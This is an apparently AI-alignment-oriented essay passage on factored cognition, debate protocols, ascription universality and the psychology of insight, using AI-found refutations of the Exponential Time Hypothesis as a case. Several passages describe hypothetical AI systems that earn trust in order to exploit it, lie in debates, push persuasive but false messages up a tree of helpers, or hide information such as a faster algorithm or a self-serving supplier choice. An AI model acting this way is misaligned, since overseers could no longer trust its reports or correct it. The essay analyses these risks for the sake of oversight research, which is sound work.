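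Harth intends this only as an approximation, since real progress comes in jumps. The approximation also assumes that the helper's understanding disappears when her time runs out. If she could pass all of it on, her successor would start at 117 and need 23 more questions. Harth doubts that she could, because she would have to turn her understanding into text and her successor would have to turn the text back into understanding. The helper could also ask somebody else what to ask next, but Harth expects that question to be about as hard as the problem itself. McCaffrey's two questions are an exception, at least for physical puzzles, because they lead people to describe a wick as string without understanding why string would help.

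A poor division can also help someone reach a solution. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Garrabrant listed the properties that such a method should have, then invented systems that had one property each, systems that combined several, and finally one that had them all. The finished method has no separate parts that match the properties on his list. Dividing the problem helped him find the method, but he couldn't have assembled it from the pieces, and he learned from each attempt himself.

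Wei Dai objects to Wentworth's use of evidence from companies. In the economic theories he has studied, inefficiencies inside and between firms come from people wanting different things. The copies in an HCH tree would all want the same thing, and their labour would be practically free. Dai is sceptical of HCH himself, but asks why shared goals and unlimited help still wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth answers that coordination is also hard for people who agree. He has worked at start-ups of about twenty people who mostly shared a goal but had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house early in the pandemic, where the residents trusted one another to be honest but still spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Then they agreed that anybody could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance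 of catching the virus, and most of the negotiating stopped.

The house is good evidence that people with shared goals still need to exchange information, but that with the right arrangement they can exchange very little. This worked because the residents could express everything that mattered about a visit to a friend as one number. Nobody could have done the same for the tack box before thinking of it as a shelf.

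On free labour, Wentworth argues that if hiring more coordinators kept helping, he would expect most organisations to spend most of their money on them, and they don't. He concedes that managers may hire too few because coordinators would compete with them for influence. Shah adds that copies of one model have an advantage no company has, because researchers would have to develop an elaborate way of working only once and every copy could then use it. Wentworth accepts this and thinks testing it on people should be a high priority. He gives less weight to Shah's suggestion that enormous groups might use strategies unavailable to small ones, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

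Wei Dai's question remains open. The start-ups had shared goals but not free labour, and no real organisation has had both. Wentworth also cites Ought's relay experiment, in which people worked on programming problems in short turns, but it too involved a limited number of people. His examples suggest that people are unlikely to divide unfamiliar problems well at the first attempt. They are weaker evidence about what a group could do if it could try thousands of divisions and discard most of them.

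### Which of these problems also affect checking

The Ramanujan argument is mainly about how results are found. Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, and mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them. A proof doesn't have to follow the thoughts that led to the theorem, so people can check it without observing those thoughts.

Checking gets harder when an intuition comes without a proof. Christiano warns that an argument for why a method works can be much harder to find than the method itself, and much longer. Some good methods may have no clear argument in their favour, only a record of success. Christiano suggests that a group can still check whether the past statements of the intuition's source were true. Wei Dai points out that a perfect record fits equally well with a source that is always right and one that is right only when somebody can check,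 so more successes can't show which it is. Christiano replied that the second possibility isn't necessarily catastrophic, but it becomes so if the source is trying to cause harm, for example by earning people's trust in order to exploit it later.

Yudkowsky's argument is a direct objection to checking reasoning step by step. People who don't understand Hessian-free optimization can confirm every subtraction in a design that uses it and still not know whether the design will do good or harm. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's story of an English speaker who follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese without understanding the messages. That person could order a meal in Chinese without being able to choose what to eat. Yudkowsky argues that the helpers' good intentions likewise have no effect on a plan that none of them understands.

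Christiano thinks dangerous behaviour comes from specific kinds of optimisation, so he wants to start with helpers that do none of it and combine them in ways that add none. If that worked, it would guard against plans steered towards harm, but not against honest mistakes. A group of well-meaning people can accept a false claim that one problem reduces to another, because none of them understands both problems.

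Byrnes's point applies to checking whenever a step is a rule with exceptions. A checker who sees only "Python code runs the same on both systems" will probably approve it, though a colleague who knows about file paths would object. Most engineering plans have this weakness, but formal proofs don't, because whether a line follows depends only on the lines it cites.

Wentworth describes another way checking can fail in a large tree. A helper far down might ignore her question and reply with a compelling argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the people above her find it compelling, they will pass it on. A big enough tree will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those people found hardest to resist, whether or not they were true. This can happen even if everybody means well. Wentworth would be much more optimistic if the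 helpers could run experiments, because then a persuasive claim would also have to pass a test.

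## The case for finding insights anywhere and checking them in parts

Mathematicians have proved nearly all of Ramanujan's results without learning to think as he did. The third position treats this as the normal case. Any process may produce the reframing, even a lucky guess, as long as somebody can support it with an argument that people can check in short steps. A tree of helpers therefore doesn't need to be able to notice the tack box. The drawback is that the overseer learns nothing from watching the search and has to rely entirely on the argument.

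### An opponent who picks the step to check

Some arguments are too long for one person to check every step. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second AI system should choose which steps the person looks at.

Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One wins only if the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If the question is where the judge should go on holiday, Alice might suggest Alaska and Bob might suggest Bali. Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. All the arguments about holidays would form an enormous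 tree, but a debate follows a single branch because a debater who switches to another line of argument loses.

These rules don't restrict how Alice arrives at her answer. She could get it from a sudden insight, as Ramanujan did, and would only have to defend it.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how much work this can save. In a smaller version of their example, suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob identifies a wrong count, and Alice has to split it in the same way.

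| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32 to 63 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48 to 63 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 48 to 55 |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 48 to 51 |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 48 to 49 |
| 48 to 49 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 49 |

The judge adds two small numbers in each round and, after the last round, checks whether 49 is prime. Since 49 is 7 × 7, Alice loses. If she had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to point to. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers below a billion billion would take only about 60 rounds.

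Counting primes belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. "Modest" means that the memory grows no faster than some polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³, where *n* is the length of the question. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE there is a judge who does only a polynomial amount of work and who gets the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. The proof uses the fact that every yes-or-no question in PSPACE is equivalent to a question about a game:

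Is there an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ … that makes *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) true?

Here *q* is the original question and *H* is a quick test that the judge can run. Alice makes the "there is" moves and Bob makes the "for every" moves. Alice has a winning strategy if the answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no. Without Bob, the judge could settle only problems in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that Alice can present.

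Debate also offers an answer to Harth's worry that most of the effort goes into working out the next useful question. A person has to think of that question in a tree of helpers, but in a debate Bob does, and he may be far more capable than any person. Irving and colleagues therefore expect debate to work even when no human could have found the right subquestions.

### What the result assumes

The theorem assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can establish. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he can't refute. Equally strong debaters may also face an argument whose flaw neither can find, which researchers call an obfuscated argument.

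Bob also needs to know the right count for every range in dispute, which could take an enormous amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. The judge can do even less work. According to a theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places the judge has to look at in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Making a question a thousand times longer therefore adds only about ten times as many places as doubling its length does.

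The judge in these theorems is a program that never makes a mistake on the last step, but a human judge might. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate narrows until the judge has to decide whether one statement about "free functors" follows from three others about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". Someone who knows none of these terms may still see that it does. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy and don't claim to know whether people can make such judgments reliably.

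One test of the basic idea used programs. A judging program learned to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and two players who could see the whole digit then took turns revealing pixels to it. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one chosen in advance. The judging program was right 59.4% of the time when it saw random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. So a judge who sees very little can do much better if opponents choose what to show. This was an easy test, though, because the players couldn't lie about a pixel, while in most arguments either side can make a false statement.

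The theorem also requires a precise question. Irving and colleagues warn that people often reason with concepts they can't formalise, and that a debate about one line of evidence may not settle a question that depends on weighing many. This matters for reframings because the reduction claim is often the informal part. In the candle problem, Bob could point out that a candle on a drip tray isn't fixed to the wall, and any judge would agree. If a cook has turned "give her a good dinner" into "impress her", Bob may have a good objection, but the debate won't end in a step that a judge can check directly.

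### An insight that no person had

In mathematics, a computer can check every step, so nobody has to choose which ones to examine. People and AI systems write proofs in the programming language Lean, and its checker tests whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed logical rules. This is about as pure as a local check can be, since the test is the same for every theorem.

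In October 2026, AI systems used this kind of proof to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three variables. Trying all the settings takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, a 31-digit number for 100 variables. Some methods take fewer steps, but the hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999, and researchers used it to argue that many other problems are hard.

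Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains the algorithm that OpenAI announced on 26 October. Leaving out a polynomial factor, its running time is at most 2 to the power of

*C* × *n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The part that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

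OpenAI's proof came from an internal model. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), shortly afterwards. The paper reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens of output, or roughly ten million words. Nobody has to read that output to check the result. Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the paper's web page describes the level of human understanding as "some parts".

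Both algorithms count the settings that meet all the conditions, which is harder than finding out whether any exist. The reduction claim here is that a suitable setting exists exactly when the count is above zero, which takes one line to check.

Lean checked a slightly weaker result than OpenAI announced. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the formula in the Lean version has the square of log log *n* where the paper has log log *n*. This makes the algorithm a little slower, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means, so a misstated theorem can pass. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked that separately. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he doesn't judge the proof, but he confirms that the Lean statement correctly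 expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. He could do this without following the argument that Lean checked, so the checking was successfully split even though nobody had split the discovery.

Anthropic left more of this work to its models. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the company as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. Lean's check doesn't depend on these reviewers, but someone who reads the printed proof to learn why the theorem is true relies on the models' judgement that the two versions match.

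Szeider also calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the announced speed tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could ever store such an input, so nobody could have tested the algorithm on one, and all the evidence that it works had to come from the proof.

### How quickly people caught up

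By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, giving up some of the algorithm's speed to make the argument easier to follow. Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that, a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs.

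The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, and people were simplifying its refutation within two days. This suggests that finding an approach was much harder than following one, as the third position requires. The people simplifying the refutation also had the advantage of knowing that the hypothesis was false. Before October, a researcher who spent a year trying to refute it risked ending with no result.

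Believing a conjecture can hold people back, just as believing that a box is only packaging can. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says that people had probably made less progress because they thought the conjecture was true. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new. This also gives some support to Christiano's first position, because a helper could easily have listed "the conjecture is true" as an assumption and somebody else could have tried dropping it, although the difficult part was making that trial succeed.

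### Proofs that came with their own divisions

Two older computer-checked proofs started from ideas that people already had. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Walter Feit and John Thompson had published their proof, about 250 pages long, in 1963, and Gonthier's team took about six years to formalize it. In 2014, a team led by Thomas Hales finished a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Hales had announced his original proof in 1998.

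Formalization divides well among a team because mathematicians have already split most of a published proof into lemmas, which are smaller results with precise statements. One member can write out the proof of a lemma while taking the others for granted, and the checker will reject any attempt to prove a lemma that is false as stated. Nobody had a list of lemmas to hand out before the model found its algorithm for 3-SAT. The formalizations are therefore good evidence that a group can check an insight in parts, but little evidence about whether it could find one that way.

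The work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is harder to classify. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Lean checked the proof. But an agent can read far more than one of Ought's helpers could in fifteen minutes, so the number of agents doesn't show that small, self-contained subtasks were enough.

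Mathematics also suits the third position unusually well. People could state exactly what would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis decades before anybody refuted it. Few people who ask for a business plan or a medical treatment can state what they want that precisely.

### Knowing what the system knows

In 1985, Fortnow's doctoral adviser asked him to read the draft of a difficult proof. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours on it until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser then asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. He says he only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

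For mathematicians, this is mostly a reason to keep working. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "raw research data" that researchers still have to turn into understanding. For people overseeing a powerful AI system, it could be a safety problem, because the system may have information that matters to them but doesn't appear in any step of its argument.

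The overseer needs a property that Christiano calls ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has this property if it knows everything useful that the system knows. It is hard to say what a system knows when it may be unwilling or unable to tell anyone. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes ascribing beliefs to the system, which means working out from its behaviour what it must believe.

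One of his examples is a program that learns to label photographs. It searches through simple rules until it finds one that labels a training set correctly, then applies that rule to a new photograph and answers "dog". If the rule detects a curve that often appears in pictures of dogs, it is reasonable to say that the program believes the new photograph contains that curve. An overseer who sees a dog in the photograph has checked the answer, but may know nothing about the curve.

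To make this precise, Christiano brings in an observer who compares the overseer's beliefs with the program's. The overseer is better informed, in the observer's view, if the observer would adopt the overseer's estimate of any quantity *X*, whatever else they learned about the two sets of beliefs:

E[*X* | Φ] = E[E_A[*X*] | Φ]

E is the observer's expectation, E_A[*X*] is the overseer's estimate of *X*, and Φ is any simple fact about what the overseer and the program believe. Let *X* be 1 if the curve is in the photograph and 0 if it isn't. The overseer estimates a 20% chance that the curve is there, while the program's behaviour implies 90%. If learning both figures would raise the observer's estimate above 20%, then the observer thinks the program knows something that the overseer doesn't, and the overseer fails the test.

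The overseer has to pass for every quantity and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the least precise part of the definition. His rule of thumb is that the hard thinking shouldn't happen in the method of ascribing beliefs. No single overseer could pass for every possible system, because there is always a more sophisticated system, so he lets the overseer grow with the system it oversees. A method for building overseers is ascription universal if, for each system, it produces an overseer that passes, ideally with only slightly more computing power than the system.

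This would be valuable if a system were planning to deceive its overseer. An observer who trusts the overseer's beliefs over the system's, even after learning about both, has no reason to expect the plan to work. The plan could still work, because the observer could be wrong.

A valid proof doesn't give this protection. Anthropic's proof would be just as valid if the model had known a much faster algorithm and left it out. An AI system can also have a hidden reason for choosing one valid answer over another. Suppose the village council asks a system to design a footbridge that costs less than 150,000 pounds and can carry a certain load, and the system provides a design with a proof that it meets both conditions. Thousands of other designs might also meet them. If the system chose this design because it uses a part that only one company sells, every step of the proof is still sound, but the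 council doesn't know why the system chose it.

Debate could help here because Bob would gain by telling the council about the part, but he can do that only if he knows about it. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal calculations. They think this would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute.

Short steps may make ascription universality harder to achieve. Christiano worries that people will behave badly if they have to deal with arbitrarily complex material, so he would restrict what each person in the tree can see. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once, as Byrnes's engineers do, and the restriction would stop them from using it. Christiano thinks the remaining knowledge is probably good enough, but finds it hard to say how anyone would judge that. He doubts that any of the practical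 versions he lists, including debate and HCH, would be universal without further ideas. Zhu's doubts about reproducing Ramanujan's intuitions also apply here.

### When checking the result is enough

An overseer can ignore how a system found its answer if people can list everything they need from the answer and check it against that list. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis meets this condition. People want to know whether the hypothesis is true, and any valid refutation settles that, regardless of why the system tried the algorithm that refutes it.

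The condition fails for the footbridge because many designs would pass and the council cares which one it gets. It also fails when people rely on an answer in situations that nobody checked. The program that looks for a curve might label every test photograph correctly and then label a coiled rope as a dog. An overseer could have predicted that mistake from knowing about the curve, but not from checking the labels alone.

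People can sometimes fix this by adding to the list. The council could require that at least three companies sell every part, and a proof could then cover that too. But someone on the council would first have to realise that the supplier matters, and checking the original proof would not show them that.

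## Is restructuring a special process or ordinary search?

Whether a group can find a reframing by dividing the work depends partly on how a person finds one alone. If restructuring is a kind of search, a coordinator can assign parts of it to different people, as with any other search. If it is a separate mental process that nobody can start on purpose, it is hard to see what the coordinator could assign. Psychologists have debated for decades which it is, mostly using puzzles with matchsticks and dots.

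### Relaxing constraints and breaking up chunks

Representational change theory grew out of work by the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson in the 1980s and 1990s, and Knoblich and colleagues made it testable. On this theory, past experience leads people into an impasse, and continued failure then triggers a change in how they see the problem. One such change is constraint relaxation, in which people drop an assumption about which moves are allowed or what counts as a solution. Another is chunk decomposition, in which they break a familiar pattern into parts that can be combined differently. Knoblich and colleagues don't claim that people do either deliberately.

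The theory predicts which changes will be hardest. A constraint has a wide scope if dropping it would force people to revise much of their picture of the problem, and people should be slower to drop wide constraints than narrow ones. A chunk is loose if its parts mean something by themselves and tight if they don't, and tight chunks should be harder to break up. A chess player who recognises a familiar group of pieces still sees a bishop and a pawn, so the group is a loose chunk. The Roman numeral X is a tight chunk because its two slanted strokes mean little to most people by themselves.

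Knoblich and colleagues tested these predictions with false equations in Roman numerals, laid out in matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick, without discarding it. Twenty students at the University of Hamburg attempted four types of equation, with up to five minutes for each problem, and then attempted a second set of the same types.

| Type | False equation | Solution | What has to change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
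|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | A number | 40 seconds | 33 seconds |
| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | A number and the plus sign | 155 seconds | 38 seconds |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | The plus sign and the form of the equation | 300 seconds | 10 seconds |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by splitting the X | 140 seconds | 42 seconds |

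In type A, the solver moves a stick from one number to the other. In type B, the upright stick of the plus sign becomes part of a III. In type C, the solver turns the same stick on its side to make a second equals sign, and has to accept a statement with no calculation in it. In type D, the solver slides one stick of the X across to make a V.

The median times for the first set followed the predicted order. The median for type C was the full five minutes, so at least half the students failed to solve it. Another 38 people worked on new equations and produced the same order, with medians of 43, 126, 300 and 104 seconds.

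In the second set the differences disappeared, and type C took a median of ten seconds. Many of the students hadn't discovered the second equals sign themselves, because the experimenters had told the solution to anyone who ran out of time. So this reframing is as easy to pass on as "the box could be a shelf", but that doesn't explain how the first person finds it.

Knoblich and colleagues accept that people try one move after another until something works, but object that trial and error alone doesn't explain why some moves occur to people so much later than others. Each solution is a single move, and III = III + III contains only 13 sticks. A patient person could pick up each stick in turn and try it everywhere, so people must be leaving some moves out.

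### Following a measure of progress until it fails

MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle have a different explanation for why people leave moves out. In *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, Ormerod and MacGregor (2020) describe solvers who choose whichever move seems to bring them closest to the goal, a strategy called hill climbing. They look for new kinds of move only when no familiar move makes enough progress. In *What makes an insight problem?*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2004) found that people used hill climbing in one version of a six-coin puzzle.

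The main example is the nine-dot problem. Nine dots form a three-by-three square, and the solver has to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen. Fewer than 5% of people succeed. The measure of progress is the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left, which is how many new dots the next line needs to cover. The table compares a typical failure with the solution.

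| Line | New dots needed | Failed attempt | New dots | Solution | New dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | Up the left column | 3 | Up the left column and one space beyond it | 3 |
| 2 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | Along the top row | 2 | Diagonally down to one space right of the bottom row, through the middle dots of the top row and right column | 2 |
| 3 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | Down the right column | 2 | Back along the bottom row to the left corner | 2 |
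| 4 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | Back along the bottom row | 1 | Diagonally up through the centre to the top right corner | 2 |

The two attempts score the same for the first three lines. A solver who stays inside the square therefore sees no sign of trouble until the last line, when she has only one dot left over and probably feels close to a solution.

This account predicts that people can do better when they are given a first line that stays inside the square than when they are given one that leaves it. *Modelling insight*, by Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, reports that they did. This is surprising if people mainly need to realise that they can leave the square, because a line that already leaves it should then help more. The paper's explanation is that an inside line can make the familiar moves run out sooner. For example, after a diagonal from corner to corner and a second line that covers two new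 dots, no third line inside the square covers more than one, so the solver fails one line earlier and starts looking for something else.

Ormerod and colleagues also wrote a program that works this way. It looks for the line that covers the most new dots and draws it if it meets the standard. When no line does, the program compares the best lines so far and uses what they have in common to suggest new ones. For instance, if the dots on a line are one unit apart, it tries extending the line by one unit, which can take the line outside the square. In batches of 50 runs, it solved the problem less than 5% of the time, a rate similar to people's. It also quickly solved a version with 13 dots, in which the lines never have to turn in an empty space.

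The program is good evidence that a reframing can come from ordinary steps. A person could carry out each step without knowing what it was for. But its designers chose how to represent the dots and which properties of the lines to compare, so they built part of the reframing into the program. The match with human success rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because many programs that are bad at the problem would solve it less than 5% of the time.

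### Why permission to leave the square helps so little

In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba gave people the clue that was supposed to let them solve such problems, but many still couldn't. They concluded that the idea of insight explained very little. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that a problem may require several other steps besides an insight, any of which can go wrong (mentioned in Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987, *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*).

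In *Training for Insight*, Kershaw and Ohlsson name three such difficulties in the nine-dot problem: turning where there is no dot, drawing lines that cross, and picking up the dots in the interior. The solution in the table requires all three, since it turns twice in empty space, its second and fourth lines cross, and its last line passes through the centre. Ohlsson developed representational change theory, but he doesn't think one wrong assumption explains all of the difficulty. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne argue that the problem is hard because difficulties of perception, knowledge and process interact.

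The clue also makes the search larger. A path of four lines has five points (a start, three turns and an end). If every point has to be on a dot, there are at most 9⁵ paths, or 59,049. If the solver adds a ring of empty positions around the square, each point has 25 possible places, and the maximum rises to almost 9.8 million. That is about 165 times as many paths, and the clue doesn't indicate which ones to try.

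This is a problem for the plan of listing 30 assumptions and dropping them one at a time. If a coordinator dropped the assumption about staying inside the square and one helper then failed to solve the puzzle in fifteen minutes, the coordinator would probably cross the right idea off the list.

### Both accounts on the same matchsticks

Ormerod and MacGregor tested the two theories together by changing the size of the numbers in matchstick equations. When the two sides are far apart, changing a small number obviously won't close the gap, so people who follow a measure of progress should move on sooner to other parts of the equation. Nothing in representational change theory implies that size should matter.

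In the first experiment, 121 adults each tried one equation, which required moving a stick from either a loose chunk or a tight one. In the second, 133 adults tried an equation that either required adding a second equals sign or started with two. The table shows the share of people who solved each kind. It omits the equations that started with two equals signs, which more than 70% of people solved regardless of the size of the numbers.

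| What the solution required | Small numbers | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up a loose chunk | 77% | 90% |
| Breaking up a tight chunk | About 40% | 77% |
| Making a second equals sign | 12% | 62% |

Each theory explains part of these results. Tight chunks and the unfamiliar form made the equations harder, as Knoblich and colleagues would expect, and large numbers removed much of the difficulty. Large numbers also changed people's first ideas on the equations with a tight chunk, where 76% of people first tried a loose stick when the numbers were small, but only 52% did when they were large.

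Ormerod and MacGregor conclude that past knowledge makes the problems hard and that people eventually solve them by searching for progress. They see no need for a process that relaxes constraints. They also ask how the mind would switch off its knowledge of arithmetic during a puzzle and switch it back on afterwards.

The effect is impressively large, but the conclusion goes further than the experiments support. In the first experiment, the tight chunk was a plus sign in the equation with small numbers and a numeral in the one with large numbers, and Knoblich and colleagues would also expect the numeral to be easier. In the second, an LI (51) plainly unbalanced the equation with large numbers, and the right move happened to involve that numeral. So people can reach a reframing by following a measure of progress when that measure leads them to the right place. Four of the 32 people given the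 equation with small numbers found the second equals sign with almost no such help, and the experiment doesn't show how.

The theories can also describe different stages of one solution. In *Search and insight processes in card sorting games*, Öllinger, Szathmáry and Fedor (2023) had people sort cards by an unknown rule, with feedback after each card. Most people expect to match colour, number or shape, but the hidden rule paired each card with the one that shared none of these. Öllinger and colleagues assumed that players would first have to give up the idea of matching and then search deliberately for another rule. If this is right, only the first stage might be impossible to split into short steps. Once someone writes "the rule may not be about matching", others can propose rules and test them against the record of past cards.

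### Whether the solution arrives suddenly

An ordinary search often gives people some sense of getting closer. To see whether insight does too, Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to mark every 15 seconds, on a line from cold to hot, how near they felt to a solution. In one of their insight problems, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days. The question is when they cover half of it, and the answer is day 59.

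In the larger of Metcalfe and Wiebe's two experiments, 73 students worked on insight problems and school algebra, and 39 of them produced usable ratings. Warmth tended to rise steadily before a correct answer in algebra and to stay lower before an insight. The average correlation between the type of problem and the steepness of the rise was 0.35, which means that when an algebra problem and an insight problem differed in steepness, the algebra problem had the steeper rise about two-thirds of the time. In the smaller experiment, which used multistep puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi instead of algebra, the correlation was 0.26. The difference is real, but many individual problems didn't follow the pattern.

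The students were also poor judges of what they could solve. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%, and they expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%. They also ranked the problems by how likely they were to solve them. These rankings predicted their results somewhat for algebra, with a correlation of 0.40, but hardly at all for insight, with a correlation of 0.08. The whole group's success rates predicted an individual's results much better, with correlations of 0.60 for algebra and 0.77 for insight.

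Someone coordinating a tree of helpers would like to give more time to those who are making progress. These results suggest that on insight problems she should put little weight on what helpers say about their progress, and more on how often other people have solved similar problems. This gives some support to Christiano's plan to train a model on the record of past searches, as long as the new problem resembles the old ones.

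Metcalfe and Wiebe chose problems that other researchers had called insight problems, and left out some that people in earlier experiments said they had solved gradually. They then proposed defining insight by a sudden rise in warmth. That may be a useful definition, but anyone who adopts it can't then use warmth ratings to show that insight is sudden.

Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, classified solutions instead of problems. They showed 36 people sets of three words, such as "power", "shoe" and "radish", and asked for a fourth that forms a compound with each, in this case "horse". People rated their warmth from 0 to 4 every five or six seconds and reported after each riddle whether they had an "Aha!" experience. Over the last three ratings, warmth rose by 2.59 points before solutions with an "Aha!" and by 1.43 points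 before those without.

This is a large difference, but the instructions had described an "Aha!" partly as understanding the solution suddenly. People whose warmth had just jumped were therefore likely to report one, so the result may mainly show that two reports of the same feeling agree. Kizilirmak and colleagues also discuss a study of magic tricks that found no difference in warmth between solutions with and without an "Aha!".

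Even if the feeling of insight is sudden, the process behind it could be gradual. According to *Intuition and Insight* (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016), people solving word riddles of this kind can often tell that three words have something in common before they can say what it is. Kizilirmak and colleagues think that associations build up outside awareness until one is strong enough to notice. If so, a group might be able to use hunches, for instance by asking many people which sets of clues belong together and spending more time on the sets most of them pick.

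Researchers can look for gradual progress by tracking eye movements instead of asking people how they feel. In a later study of matchstick equations, Knoblich and his colleagues divided each person's attempt into three equal parts. *Problem solving stages in the five square problem* (Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger, 2015) summarises the results. At first, people looked mostly at the parts of the equation that their knowledge of arithmetic suggested changing. In the later parts of the attempt, those who went on to succeed looked more at the elements that the solution required, so their attention had moved towards the answer before they gave it.

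Fedor and colleagues point out that such averages can hide what individuals do. Suppose ten people each ignore the plus sign and then suddenly notice it, the first after one minute, the second after two, and so on. The share of people looking at the plus sign would rise smoothly from 0 to 100%, even though nobody's attention shifted gradually. Evidence about individuals is therefore more useful. Kizilirmak and colleagues describe another study of magic tricks, in which people repeatedly rated how relevant various verbs were to how a trick worked. The ratings moved towards the right verbs gradually when people solved the trick without an "Aha!" and more suddenly when they had one. This suggests that people can reach the same reframing either way, as Friedlander and Fine found with anagrams.

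Ormerod and Ross (2024) argue in *Modelling insight as a creative domain* that researchers now pay too much attention to how insight feels and too little to how people come to understand something new. The second question is the important one for splitting the reasoning into steps people can check, because a sudden feeling would be no obstacle if the steps behind it were ordinary.

### How often people get stuck first

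If failure causes restructuring, most insights should follow an impasse. Fedor and colleagues looked for impasses by using software to record every move people made in a puzzle where matchsticks form a cross of five squares. The solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares of the same size, and many people fail because they try to keep the shape in one piece. They counted a person as searching while she put sticks in new places or took them from new ones, and as stuck if she made at least three moves in a row using only places she had already used, or paused for unusually long.

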